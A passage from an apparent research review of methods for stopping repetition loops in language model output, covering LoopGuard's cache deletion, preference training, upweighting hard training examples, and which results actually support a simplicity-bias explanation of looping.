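Lazaridis and colleagues found something similar with Liquid AI's preference training, which teaches a model to prefer other tokens at the point where a loop began. In Qwen3.5-4B, the training eliminated all 181 loops detected on 400 test prompts, but 113 of those 181 answers still ran to the length limit. Stopping a model from repeating the last item on a list doesn't help it recall the next one.

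### Intervening once a loop has begun

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks loops by stopping the model from attending to the repeated text. During generation, a transformer stores the attention vectors of earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for signs of a loop, such as few different tokens, high compressibility and a run of very confident predictions. When at least two signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some of the recent text.

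On prompts designed to cause loops, two models with one to two billion weights looped in 93.5% to 100% of greedy outputs. LoopGuard reduced this to between 1.3% and 2.7%. In a separate test, deleting text from the cache continuously, rather than waiting for a loop, still left 80% of outputs looping. Another method, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, made loops slightly more frequent on prompts that didn't already cause them every time, probably because repeated tokens attract attention.

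These rates count only outputs still running near the 2,500-token limit, so an output that repeated itself for a while and then recovered could be left out of the count. LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per output on average, which suggests that the models often started repeating again. The experiment is good evidence that repeated text in the context keeps a loop going. It doesn't show why the loop began, and Xu, Wu and colleagues say their method doesn't address causes in training.

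### Giving hard examples more weight

The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to reduce simplicity bias and see whether repetition declines. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* proposes a way to reduce the bias. The method trains a small model for a third of a pass through the data, records its loss on each example at five checkpoints, and uses those losses to sort the examples into two groups. The main model then trains on extra copies of the examples whose loss stays high, which probably lack an easy pattern for the model to learn.

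In a collection of 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions, about 38% of the examples were hard in this sense. One extra copy of each would raise their share to 55%. Fine-tuning four models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion weights on the adjusted data improved their accuracy on mathematics tests by up to 18% in relative terms. Adding the same number of random examples made little difference, and adding easy ones lowered accuracy, so the gain didn't come from longer training.

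The reported experiments measure accuracy but not repetition. The models answered with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,048 tokens, conditions in which loops could easily appear, so counting loops in the same outputs would be a simple first test. A decline in loops would still need careful interpretation, because a model that solves more problems is less likely to get stuck, and an example can be hard because its subject is rare rather than because its patterns are complicated.

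### Which successes support the hypothesis?

Repetition penalties, unlikelihood training, LoopGuard, hiding repeated words from attention and raising the temperature would all reduce loops whatever causes them, because they act on the repetition itself, so their success is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis inspired self-contrastive training, but the success of that method is hardly better evidence, since the calculation above shows that it would suppress repetition even in a model without any bias.

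Contrastive decoding supports part of the hypothesis. It works best when the amateur is much weaker than the expert, which suggests that larger or better-trained models have the same faults as weaker ones, but to a smaller degree. However, frequent patterns or the architecture could cause those faults as easily as simple patterns could. DITTO's lower perplexity is the best sign that a trained model assigns too much probability to continued repetition, but it doesn't show the cause either.

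A fairer trial of self-contrastive training would change only the source of the added logits. Researchers could compare a truly early checkpoint, a fully trained model, and an artificial model that only raises the probability of words already used. They would adjust the strength of each so that perplexity on human text was the same, then count loops. If the hypothesis is right, the early checkpoint should remove the most loops. If the artificial model did just as well, the method would be a repetition penalty applied during training.
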